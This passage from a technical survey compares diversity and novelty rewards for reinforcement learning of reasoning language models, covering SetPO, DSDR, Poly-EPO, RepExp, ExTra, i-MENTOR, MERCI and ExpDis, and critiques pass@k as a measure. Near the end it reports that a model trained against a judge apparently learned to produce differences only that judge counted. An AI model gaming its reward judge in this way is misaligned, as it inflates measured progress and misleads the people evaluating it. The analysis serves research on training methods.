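The credit goes to every solution, right or wrong. With the similarities assumed above, it is +0.015 for the geometry solution, −0.007 for each algebra solution and +0.009 for each wrong one. Their GRPO runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, used a weight $\lambda$ of 0.05, so the geometry solution's advantage would rise by 0.0007. Even if five solutions in a group of six were identical and the sixth had no similarity to them, the sixth would gain only 0.01.

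The reported gains are surprisingly large for such a small term. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K and tested it on six benchmarks. Average pass@1 rose from 47.2% to 52.8% when they added SetPO to GRPO, and from 51.7% to 53.8% when they added it to DAPO, where $\lambda$ was four times as large. The credit may matter mainly in groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong, where it is the only signal. Such groups should be common on GSM8K, since the GRPO model solves 89% of its test questions. Still, the size of the gain is hard to derive from the formula.

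On Countdown, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, SetPO raised the number of problems for which Qwen2.5-3B found at least two distinct correct solutions from 351 to 415. On those problems, it found 3.5 solutions on average, compared with 2.3 under GRPO. The amount of variety this represents depends on what counts as distinct. The paper's example has seven expressions for reaching 63 from 54, 24, 21 and 3, but they contain only two ideas, $54+(24-21)\times3$ and $54/3+24+21$. The other five are versions of these with the terms reordered or signs swapped.

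An illustration from competition mathematics shows a different flaw. The task is to find the smallest number base with a certain property. One solution rearranges an equation and the other restricts the range of a variable, but both then propose trying every base in turn and state the correct answer, 211, without doing the search. The verifier accepts both because it checks only the answer, so neither correctness gating nor a better measure of difference would catch the missing search.

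*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) gives set-level credit only to correct solutions. It measures diversity with the determinant of a similarity matrix, which for two solutions with similarity $s$ is $1-s^2$. The determinant is 0.51 at a similarity of 0.7, 0.19 at 0.9 and zero for duplicates. Correct solutions that add more to the group's diversity get a larger share of a fixed total reward.

### When every solution is correct

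GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight correct solutions, and neither does Uniqueness-Aware RL, because it multiplies an advantage that is already zero. Yet these are the groups in which a model can best afford to vary its methods. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, give correct solutions a small bonus so that such groups are no longer uniform:

$$\tilde r_i=\begin{cases}1+\lambda_d\,\bar d_i & \text{if solution } i \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

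The score $\bar d_i$, which has an upper limit, averages a solution's embedding distance from the rest of the group with the share of its formulas that appear in no other solution. GRPO then normalises the new rewards as usual.

The weight $\lambda_d$ is only 0.001, but its effect depends on the group. In the group of eight with two wrong solutions, suppose $\bar d$ is 0.1 for algebra and 0.3 for geometry. The rewards are 1.0001 and 1.0003, and both advantages still round to +0.58. If all eight solutions are correct, seven by algebra and one by geometry, the rewards still differ by 0.0002, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that difference, giving the geometry solution +2.65 and each algebra solution −0.38. GRPO would assign the same advantages if the geometry solution were right and the other seven were wrong. The small weight therefore does not limit the bonus's effect in all-correct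 groups, unless the constant that prevents division by zero is of similar size.

This restores the missing signal but makes the quality of the score critical. If all eight solutions used algebra and differed only in wording, the normalisation would enlarge those differences just as much. Counting formulas does not solve this, because rearranging an equation produces a new formula.

DSDR also adds an entropy bonus for correct solutions only, with more weight on distinctive ones. Each correct solution's weight is proportional to $e^{\tau\bar d_i}$, with $\tau=5$. In the group with six correct solutions, the geometry solution would get 35% of the entropy bonus and each algebra solution 13%. Averaging over tokens keeps long solutions from getting a larger bonus just because they are long.

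Wan and colleagues trained on the DAPO questions and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. The scores are accuracies averaged over 16 samples per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.7 | 39.6 |
| DAPO | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| DSDR | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| DSDR without the diversity reward | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| DSDR without the coupled entropy term | 34.9 | 41.2 |

The gains are among the largest for any method of this kind, although they were much smaller on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 1.6 points over GRPO. The diversity reward mattered more for the 1.7B model and the entropy term for the 4B model. The diversity reward hardly changes groups with both right and wrong solutions, so its 5.4-point gain on the 1.7B model probably comes from groups in which every solution was right. A run with random bonuses in those groups would help show whether the gain depends on rewarding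 distinct solutions or whether any pressure against the usual solution would produce it.

DSDR also had higher pass@k than DAPO, and GPT-5.2 rated its solutions as more diverse. But the two solutions that the paper presents as distinct strategies both set up the same four congruences modulo 7 and solve them by elimination. They count as one strategy under the definition of Lee and colleagues, who look for different tools, setups or viewpoints.

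*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) explicitly separates the two situations by using a special procedure to find unusual approaches only when all eight solutions in a group are correct. Its most common approach often matches GRPO's, but the outliers include computational shortcuts and entirely different methods. On one problem, the embeddings clearly reflected style: GRPO's solutions formed a tight cluster because their phrasing and syntax were so alike, even though most of ROAM-GRPO's solutions used the same approach.

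### Rewarding a set, including its failures

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of solutions instead of single ones. The score is the average reward in the set multiplied by the diversity of its strategies, which a language-model judge assesses by clustering the solutions:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\Big)\,d(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

To avoid sampling many separate sets, the method draws $N$ solutions and forms smaller sets of size $n$ from them, much as pass@k training does. Each solution's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. The paper proves that the resulting gradient estimate points in the right direction on average, even if the trainer scores only a random selection of the sets.

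Multiplying accuracy by diversity matters because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Training therefore favours a model whose accurate sets of solutions are also its diverse ones. If a novelty bonus were added to the accuracy reward instead, a solution could earn reward for accuracy or novelty even if the two never occurred together.

A wrong solution can gain from this. Suppose seven of eight solutions use algebra and are correct, the eighth uses geometry and is wrong, and diversity is the number of strategies in a set divided by the set's size. A set of four algebra solutions scores $1\times1/4=0.25$, while a set of three algebra solutions and the geometry solution scores $3/4\times2/4=0.375$. The wrong solution gets an advantage of +0.06 and each correct one gets −0.01, whereas GRPO would give the wrong solution −2.65 and each correct one +0.38.

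Orney and colleagues intend this, and give the example of a program that uses dynamic programming, which reuses the results of subproblems. The first version may fail its tests while exhaustive search passes, yet dynamic programming may be the better technique to learn. But the reward is the same for such an attempt as for a hopeless one, and a model could learn to include one bizarre failure among its correct solutions. The product limits this, because each further failure lowers the average reward. Orney and colleagues report gains in pass@k of up to 20% on mathematics test sets. They also report better results from majority voting, which would suffer if the extra variety were mostly errors.

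If every solution is wrong, every set has an average reward of zero, so the failed attempts get no credit. Poly-EPO therefore encourages a new strategy only on questions that the model already solves another way. The next table compares the methods on this point, assuming rewards of 0 and 1.

| Method | Measure of difference | Can a wrong solution gain by being different? | Signal if all are correct | Signal if all are wrong |
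|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | Large judge | No | No | No |
| DARLING | Trained classifier | No | Yes | No |
| DRA-GRPO | Embeddings | No | Yes | No |
| SetPO | Embeddings | Yes, slightly | Yes, weak | Yes, weak |
| DSDR | Embeddings and formulas | No | Yes | No |
| Poly-EPO | Judge | Yes | Yes | No |

Methods usually gate diversity rewards on correctness to avoid rewarding errors. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), which applies a similar diversity reward to models that reason about images, makes it conditional on accuracy for this reason. However, a gated reward doesn't help with questions the model has never solved. Only SetPO encourages diversity on those questions, and only very weakly. Counts over final answers remain a more direct tool for them.

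### Accuracy on a single attempt

Rewarding the usual correct solution less could make a model abandon its most reliable method. For example, on two problems in *ROAM-GRPO*, all 16 of GRPO's solutions were correct and used the same approach, while ROAM-GRPO found other approaches but got 14 of 16 right. This drop in accuracy would affect someone who takes the model's first answer, but not someone with a verifier, because both models solve the problem within a few attempts.

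Average accuracy mostly rose, with DARLING, SetPO and DSDR all improving on GRPO. DARLING's largest gains came on HMMT, the hardest of its four benchmarks, where the 4B model's pass@1 rose from 7.1% to 10.3% and its pass@128 from 26.7% to 39.2%. A plausible reason is that a second method helps on questions where the model's usual one fails. A diversity reward also slows sharpening on questions the model has already mastered, as F-GRPO and pass@k training do, and some of the gain may come from that alone. Comparing diversity rewards with those simpler methods would help separate the two explanations.

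Wan and colleagues prove that if the weight on their entropy term is small enough, the best policy under the combined objective still has the highest possible accuracy. The proof assumes a gap between the best achievable accuracy and the next best, which may not exist for a network with continuously adjustable parameters. Without that gap, the optimal policy's accuracy can still fall below the maximum by at most the weight times the maximum entropy. For a weight of 0.001 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is $0.001\times\ln(100{,}000)\approx0.012$, or 1.2 percentage points. These guarantees apply only to the optimum, and training may stop far from it. In practice, training became unstable and collapsed when the weight was too high.

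A schedule can also limit the loss. *All Roads Lead to Rome* divides the samples for one question into several groups, computes advantages within each group, and rewards solutions that are far from those in other groups. It encourages this separation early in training, then gradually shifts the emphasis towards finding the best solution. Chen, Qin and colleagues similarly got their best puzzle results by using pass@k training first and ordinary training afterwards.

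## Novelty measured in hidden states and by learned predictors

At each token, a language model's last layer outputs a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far and from which the model predicts the next token. In October 2025, Tuyls and colleagues proposed RepExp, which rewards a solution for having hidden states unlike those of the other solutions in its group. It needs no judge, answer parser or extra network. Other methods train an extra network to learn which solutions are familiar.

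### How RepExp scores a solution

RepExp averages the last-layer hidden state over all the tokens of a solution, which turns a solution of any length into one vector. During training, these states come from the frozen starting model, so the model cannot earn a bonus by changing its own representations. A random projection shortens each vector to 32 numbers (128 in the runs tested on AIME 2024), and the trainer subtracts the group's average. If $h_i$ is the vector for solution $i$, the bonus is

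$$b_i=h_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{G}h_jh_j^\top$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how heavily the group covers each direction, and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant that keeps the matrix invertible. This elliptical bonus is standard in bandit problems whose arms have known features, where it bounds the error of a linear prediction. That error is largest in directions with little data.

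Suppose three solutions have the vector $(1,0)$, a fourth has $(0,1)$, and $\lambda=1$. Without subtracting the average, $\Sigma$ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each of the three similar solutions gets a bonus of 1/4 and the fourth gets 1/2. In general, if $n$ solutions have the same unit vector and it is orthogonal to all the others, each gets $1/(n+\lambda)$. The bonus therefore acts like a count-based bonus that also works for texts that never repeat exactly. Subtracting the average first widens the gap between the two bonuses, which become 0.05 and 0.45.

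The vectors for eight real solutions, each with 32 numbers, almost always point in independent directions. If $\lambda$ were negligible, all eight solutions would therefore get the same bonus, 7/8, however similar some of them were. The regularisation makes the bonus informative by giving small differences less weight. When all the differences are small compared with $\sqrt\lambda$, the bonus is roughly a solution's squared distance from the group's average, divided by $\lambda$.

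The formula does not distinguish differences in method from differences in style. In a 500-token solution, a decision that shifts the hidden state by 10 units at each of five tokens moves the average by 0.1, while a stylistic habit that shifts every state by 0.5 moves it by 0.5. A change of method could still move the average substantially, because each hidden state also reflects the preceding text, and a solution that begins with a graph may differ at every later token. Averaging over tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the state at the last or second-to-last token, but that comparison does not separate method from style.

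### Choosing which solutions to check

Before training with the bonus, Tuyls and colleagues tested it on a simpler task. They sampled a pool of 6,400 solutions per question (8,192 for AIME 2025), picked one at random, and repeatedly added the solution with the largest bonus relative to those already picked. They counted how many solutions the verifier had to check to find a correct one. Random picking from a pool of $N$ solutions with $c$ correct ones takes $(N+1)/(c+1)$ checks on average, or about 100 if 63 of 6,400 are correct.

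For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp beat random picking by over 50% on MATH, GSM8K, a set of Python problems and the Game of 24. Stronger models benefited more, while the weakest, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, gained nothing or did worse. Gains were also larger on harder questions, including a threefold gain for Phi-4 on the hardest Game of 24 puzzles.

The gain disappeared when the pool was sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that such samples are often incoherent, and incoherent text looks novel. The bonus favors outliers, which helps only if correct solutions are more common among outliers than among typical solutions. That would also explain the other two patterns, because a weak model's outliers are more likely to be nonsense, and the typical answer to a hard question is wrong.

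Selection reduces the number of checks, but the whole pool still has to be generated first. It makes most sense when checking is expensive, as with proteins that a laboratory would have to synthesise. In an evaluation that used predicted structures in place of laboratory tests, RepExp needed 6.7 picks on average to find a plausible protein sequence, compared with 240.3 for random picking.

A second variant avoids the pool by adding the bonus to the scores of candidate tokens during generation. On 200 hard MATH problems, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling with few samples per problem, but more beyond roughly 512 to 640 samples.

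### RepExp in training

For training, Tuyls and colleagues add $0.01\,b_i$ to the reward. Since $b_i$ cannot exceed 1, the bonus has little effect in a group with both right and wrong solutions, whose rewards differ by 1. In a group of eight correct solutions, the rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO's normalisation enlarges these differences, as it did with DSDR's small bonus. RepExp therefore acts mainly on questions that the model already solves.

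RepExp gives no bonus when every solution to a question is wrong, because Tuyls and colleagues found that adding one hurt performance, even though questions without any success were one of their reasons for wanting deliberate exploration. RepExp also resets $\Sigma$ for every batch and compares a solution only with the rest of its group, so it is a form of batch exploration.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds per method and drew 256 solutions per test question. On AIME 2024, RepExp with 80 samples matched the pass rate of GRPO with 256. At large $k$, plain GRPO fell below the starting model, while RepExp matched or exceeded the starting model. The unlikeliness reward, which favours improbable correct solutions, was slightly ahead of RepExp on AIME 2024 up to $k=64$ and behind after that. On MATH and GSM8K, RepExp roughly matched or beat the unlikeliness reward from $k=2$ upwards.

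To isolate the bonuses, the researchers left out the stronger KL penalty and second update per batch that accounted for most of the unlikeliness method's original gain. The comparison is therefore a fair test of that method's bonus, but not of the full method. On AIME 2024, they used the same 30 questions to choose each method's checkpoint and to test it, which probably inflates every method's score. RepExp took about 1.37 times as long per step as GRPO because of the extra pass through the frozen model.

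The starting model assigned lower probability to the RepExp model's solutions than to its own, and equal or higher probability to the GRPO model's. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that RepExp goes beyond sharpening. The result does show that the RepExp model moved away from the starting model's usual outputs, but unusual phrasing would also lower the probability, and a bonus for unusual hidden states could reward either new reasoning or unusual phrasing.

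### Remembering recent correct solutions

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) measures novelty with a small separate sentence-embedding model instead of the trained model's hidden states. A correct solution's bonus is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any other solution in the group or to any of the six most recent correct solutions to the same question. Wrong solutions get no bonus. The trainer adds the bonus to the advantage after normalisation, with a weight of 1.

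The earlier group had five correct algebra solutions, one correct geometry solution and two wrong ones, with similarity of 0.9 within a strategy and 0.7 between strategies. If the memory holds only algebra solutions, each algebra solution gains 0.1 and the geometry solution gains 0.3, which raises their advantages from +0.58 to +0.68 and +0.88 respectively. In an all-correct group, the bonuses would stay at 0.1 and 0.3, because no later normalisation enlarges the difference. But the bonus depends only on the nearest neighbour, so two geometry solutions in one group would get just 0.1 each, however rare geometry was.

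For groups with no correct solution, ExTra instead selects the partial solution with the lowest average token entropy and has the model continue from it in a later batch. This is nearly the opposite of branching where the model is most uncertain. Among 600 partial solutions to 22 problems, those with lower entropy led to success more often, though the correlation within a problem was only −0.23.

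The next table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Continuing partial solutions only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Both | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| Both, novelty weight 5 instead of 1 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain, but multiplying its weight by five leaves the model well below plain GRPO. Hu and colleagues also tried two other novelty measures with the same continuation step, and both did worse than the embedding. Counting four-word sequences gave a pass@16 of 68.2%, and using the model's own surprise gave 67.9%. Part of their evidence for diversity is circular, because they measured the spread of the solutions with embeddings from the same family as those used to compute the bonus. Overlap in wording, a more independent measure,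 fell only slightly, from 82.8 to 80.6 on a 100-point scale.

### A novelty bonus without a verifier

A correctness gate is impossible when no program can decide what is correct. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains models on one such task, writing short fiction. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories in a group two at a time, using a list of criteria that grows during training, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. RepExp's bonus can be added to this reward. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with win rates measured against the starting model and judged by other language models.

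| Training | Creative Writing v3, wins (%) | FictionBench, wins (%) | LechMazur, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a bonus | 69.3 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| With RepExp | 48.9 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| With RepExp and a usefulness bonus | 51.1 | 66.0 | 82.3 |

In these figures, RepExp raised one score by 1.3 points and lowered two win rates by 14 and 20 points, although Motwani and colleagues write that the extras sometimes offer strong gains. The loss on Creative Writing v3 could be noise, since reordering the criteria moved that win rate between 51% and 72%. The same reorderings never moved the FictionBench win rate below 73.9%, so the loss there is less likely to be noise.

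The scale of the bonus may be part of the problem. The trainer standardises it within each group before multiplying by 0.1, so eight nearly identical stories produce as large a spread of bonuses as eight very different ones. If the judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. The bonus then varies about a third as much as the reward for quality, and a weak story can receive the bonus as easily as a good one.

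The usefulness bonus, which partly offset the loss on FictionBench, does almost the opposite. It rewards a story for making the other stories in the group easier to predict when the model reads that story first as an example.

### Random network distillation on whole solutions

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts random network distillation from video games to language models. The paper calls its method i-MENTOR, and a later version renames it IMAGINE. As in the original method, the bonus is a trained network's error in predicting the output of a frozen random network.

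The direct adaptation would score the text after every token, but short beginnings would then dominate the predictor's training. Five solutions with between 253 and 701 tokens supply 2,434 partial texts, and every solution contributes a first token while only one contributes a 700th. i-MENTOR therefore scores each complete solution once. If $e_i$ is the squared prediction error and $\mathrm{std}(e)$ a running estimate of its standard deviation, the new advantage is

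$$\hat A_i^{\text{new}}=\hat A_i+\mathbb 1\{\text{solution } i \text{ is wrong}\}\cdot\frac{e_i}{\mathrm{std}(e)}$$

Only wrong solutions earn the bonus, the reverse of ExTra's rule. Gao and colleagues reason that exploration should focus on where the model still fails, and that the bonus will shrink as failures become rarer. They add the bonus after normalisation so that it can never lower a solution's advantage.

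However, the bonus can turn a penalty into a reward. In a group of eight with one correct solution, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38, and by this formula an error of one standard deviation raises that to +0.62. On average, giving every wrong solution the same bonus $b$ adds $-b\,\nabla_\theta p$ to the update, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and this term acts to lower $p$. In large groups, GRPO without the bonus contributes at least $2\nabla_\theta p$, so a uniform bonus below 2 slows learning without reversing it. Any benefit must come from differences in novelty between wrong solutions.

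Those differences come from two very small networks, with 16-dimensional embeddings and layers of 16, 8 and 1 units. Neither network uses the language model's hidden states. Nothing in this design would make two wordings of the same method look alike, so the bonus probably responds mostly to wording.

Accuracy still rose. On four-number Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B went from 38.7% with GRPO to 47.4% with the bonus, averaged over five runs. The gain was 4.2 points on an easier version and 1.7 on GSM8K. Gao and colleagues highlight a 22% improvement on AIME 2024, which is a rise from 30.0% to 36.7%, or two questions out of 30. The AIME samples showed hardly any variety, since 32 per question solved only one more question than a single sample did, with or without the bonus.

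Gao and colleagues also report that the predictor's error fell more slowly with the bonus, and conclude that the solutions were more diverse. But the bonus rewards that same error, so the slower fall shows that the training worked as designed but doesn't show what kind of diversity it produced.

### Counting by coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate how often a language model has been in a similar position before. Each time the model writes a solution, the method, MERCI, labels every position in the text with 20 new coin flips, each +1 or −1. A second copy of the model learns to predict the flips from the text so far. Since the flips are random, the best prediction for a position is the average of all the flips it has received. After $n$ visits, the square of that average is $1/n$ in expectation. For example, the flips +1, +1, −1 and +1 average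 0.5, whose square is 1/4. Other sequences of four can give 0 or 1, but the mean over all of them is 1/4. Using 20 coins reduces the noise. The network makes similar predictions for similar texts, so a text that resembles earlier ones gets a low novelty score even if its exact wording is new.

The theory behind MERCI adds up uncertainty about the reward over the whole trace and then takes the square root, so 100 steps with a variance of 1 give 10, whereas summing each step's square root would give 100. The theory fits RLVR poorly because the reward arrives only with the final answer, and the reward at every earlier token is already known to be zero. The network measures novelty, which the theory gives little reason to add up over tokens. When Zhang and colleagues summed the square roots, average pass@k fell only from 67.4% to 66.2%.

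The safeguards matter more. MERCI keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores, drops those that are not part of a continuous run, and removes passages of code, repetition and rare characters. It then standardises the bonus within the group and sets negative values to zero. If $z_i$ is the result, the new advantage is

$$\hat A_i^{\text{new}}=\min\!\big(\hat A_i+\gamma z_i,\ \hat A_i+\alpha|\hat A_i|\big)$$

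with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma$ at most 0.4 for GRPO. The cap is the one that Cheng and colleagues use for entropy, so a wrong solution never gets a positive advantage, and groups that are all right or all wrong get nothing.

| Training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy (%) | Average pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| GRPO with MERCI, code and noise kept | 38.9 | 63.8 |
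| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 |

Here $k$ is 256 for the two AIME sets and 8 or 16 for the other four benchmarks. (The paper reports 65.8% for GRPO's pass@k, but GRPO's six scores average 65.2%.) The whole gain in pass@k over GRPO comes from four more solved AIME questions. The gain in accuracy is better supported, because all six benchmarks improved, by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

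Without the last filter, MERCI did worse than plain GRPO. Zhang and colleagues treat code as noise because the model cannot run it. But the Qwen2.5-Math models were once more accurate on the Minerva benchmark when they wrote code. By using the filter, the researchers decide by hand whether switching from prose to code counts as a new strategy, which the learned count was supposed to determine.

MERCI recovered little of the variety that GRPO lost on database queries. On Spider, a benchmark outside the training data, the starting Llama model had a pass@16 of 94.6%. GRPO lowered this to 82.9%, and MERCI raised it to 85.6%.

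### One model to explore, another to keep

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. It also notes that older reinforcement learning methods stabilised training by using a separate policy for exploration. Punjwani and Goldblum (October 2026) tried a separate exploration policy in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They argue that the verifier checks only a narrow slice of what a model can do, so a bonus may damage the model's other abilities, and the reward would neither reveal nor repair that damage.

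The ExpDis method starts two models, an explorer and a student, from the same checkpoint. The explorer trains for 200 updates with DAPO plus a novelty bonus given only to correct solutions. The bonus comes from random network distillation on the explorer's hidden states, taken from three layers and averaged over the solution. The researchers then drop any of the explorer's solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keep the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in all. The student first learns to imitate these solutions and then trains for 100 updates with DAPO and no bonus. In the multi-round version, each student becomes the starting point for the next explorer and student, within the same total of 300 updates.

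The table compares this with adding the bonus directly to DAPO. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64, in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
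| DAPO, four times the updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly lowered every score, though never by more than a point. Accuracy was below DAPO's at the weights tried, from 0.25 to 2, over three seeds. The model also scored below the starting model on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following. Its solutions varied more in wording, and on AIME 2024 the 1.7B model gave 9.4 distinct answers per question instead of 8.5, but the added variety did not improve accuracy.

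The student avoided this harm at moderate weights and did best when the explorer's weight was about 0.5. Punjwani and Goldblum are inconsistent about larger weights. They write in one passage that the student does not inherit the explorer's losses even at a weight of 2, but in a figure caption that large weights harm the student. Both could be true if the student stays above the starting model but falls below its own best result. At a weight of 2, the student gave only 7.9 distinct answers per question, compared with 23.6 for the explorer and 8.9 for the starting model.

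It is unclear how much of the student's gain comes from novelty. Replacing the random-network bonus with a version of RepExp's elliptical bonus, or with distance to the nearest earlier solutions, changed the 1.7B model's accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and all three versions beat DAPO. The shared procedure may therefore matter more than the bonus. The student's reinforcement learning also used a fifth of the baseline's learning rate, and in the F-GRPO experiments a lower learning rate alone recovered most of the lost pass@256. The ablations show that the filter and the student's final training are both necessary, but they don't include a run of the same procedure in which the explorer gets no bonus.

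### Why the reports disagree

RepExp, ExTra, i-MENTOR and MERCI all improved on their baselines, while Punjwani and Goldblum's direct bonus did not. The methods reward novelty in different places, which could partly explain the conflicting results.

| Method | Novel compared with | Wrong solutions in mixed groups | Groups all correct | Groups all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepExp | Current group | Tiny bonus | Strong signal | No signal |
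| ExTra | Group and recent correct solutions | No bonus | Bonus | Continues a partial solution |
| i-MENTOR | Whole run | Bonus | No signal | Bonus |
| MERCI | Whole run | Smaller penalty | No signal | No signal |
| Random-network bonus added to DAPO | Whole run | No bonus | Discarded | Discarded |

DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, so the direct bonus never reached the all-correct groups on which RepExp mainly acts, where a model can vary its methods with little loss of accuracy. In mixed groups, the bonus could only shift credit among correct solutions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because MERCI also ignores uniform groups and still reported gains.

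In Punjwani and Goldblum's runs, the bonus also had little decline in pass@$k$ to reverse, since DAPO raised pass@64 on all three models. Tuyls and colleagues measured up to $k=256$, where GRPO had fallen below the starting model. Punjwani and Goldblum trained on about 1,200 questions in total, four per update, so a model had few chances to narrow its answers to any one question. The predictor also had only 300 updates to learn what is familiar, so early in the run its error may reflect other properties of a solution.

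The starting models also differ. Gao and colleagues' largest gains came from a 3B base model learning a number puzzle, while the two Qwen3 models had already learned to reason from larger models trained with reinforcement learning. A base model may have more useful behaviour left to discover. The disagreement is also small in absolute terms. The direct bonus lowered accuracy by about half a point, and MERCI gained 1.7 points over GRPO with a hand-written filter but lost 1.6 without it.

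## Testing which kind of diversity survives training

Researchers who report that a bonus preserved diversity often mean that pass@k stayed high. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pass@k to measure reasoning diversity and describes this as common practice. *SPS* (2026) acknowledges that pass@k is only an indirect proxy. Pass@k can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the number of strategies a model uses, and several proposed replacements mainly measure differences in wording.

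### What pass@k mixes together

If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability 0.1, pass@8 is $1-0.9^8\approx0.57$. At a success rate of 0.2, it is 0.83. A model could improve that much just by making fewer arithmetic errors in the only method it uses.

Over several questions, pass@k also depends on how success is spread across them. Suppose one model always solves the first of two questions and never the second, while another solves each of them half the time. Both have an average accuracy of 0.5, but their pass@8 scores are 0.50 and about 1.00. The second model scores higher even if it has only one method, which works half the time.

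Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, use such a pair of models to argue for another measure, Cover@τ. It is the share of questions that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. At $\tau=0.8$, the model that always solves one question scores 50% and the other scores zero. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

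As $k$ grows, the weight in pass@k shifts towards very low success rates. At $k=128$, half the weight lies on success rates below 0.54%, where a correct answer may well be a guess. On one set of probability questions, the answers took only 30 values. Guessing among them at random gives a pass@128 of 98.7%, and the starting model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples. On a harder version of the set, the starting model beat the trained models at large $k$, but its score dropped sharply when a question counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of attempts were correct. A fall in pass@k at large $k$ may therefore mean that training removed lucky guesses.

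Cover@τ separates reliability from luck, but it does not distinguish strategies either.

### Pass@k can rise while strategies disappear

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning a model on its own shortest correct solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school problems with three seeds per method. GRPO lowered the number of distinct answers per question by 1.3, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.6. Token entropy also moved in opposite directions under the two methods. Yet pass@8 was nearly the same, at 91.4% after GRPO and 91.0% after fine-tuning, as was pass@32, at 96.9% and 97.2%.

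Most of the difference in distinct answers came from accuracy. Each problem has one correct answer, and pass@1 was 63.4% after GRPO and 57.1% after fine-tuning, so the GRPO model had fewer wrong samples that could add a distinct answer. When the researchers drew four wrong samples per question from each model, the share of distinct answers was 87.3% after GRPO and 89.8% after fine-tuning. Among correct solutions, the share of unique three-word sequences was 15% lower after GRPO. This is a difference in wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether pass@k also misses changes in strategy.

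Lee and colleagues provide better evidence on strategy. They selected problems that allow at least three approaches and had GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions by approach. Its labels matched the human labels on 85% of pairs and contradicted them on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed with each other. They then counted the approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, with pass@k measured on OlympiadBench.

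| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 |
| DQO, rewards distance between embeddings | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.85 |
| DIVER, rewards different wording | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, rewards different equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 |
| DIVER, rewards approaches found by a judge | 29.7 | 65.0 | 1.43 |

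Rewarding different wording raised pass@32 by 1.5 points over GRPO but lowered the number of approaches. Between steps 25 and 100, 81% of the gain in textual variety came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. At 7B, all three methods that reward surface differences ended with fewer approaches than GRPO. The researchers counted approaches on easier problems than the ones they used for pass@k, so the comparison is imperfect.

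The last row shows a risk of using a judge during training. A 35B model sorted the correct solutions into clusters, and each solution in a cluster of $n$ earned a reward of $1/\sqrt n$. The number of approaches fell by 18% during training according to this judge, but by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which had no part in the reward. The trained model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the training judge counted. A reward of $1/n$, close to the weight in Uniqueness-Aware RL, did little better, at 1.49 approaches.

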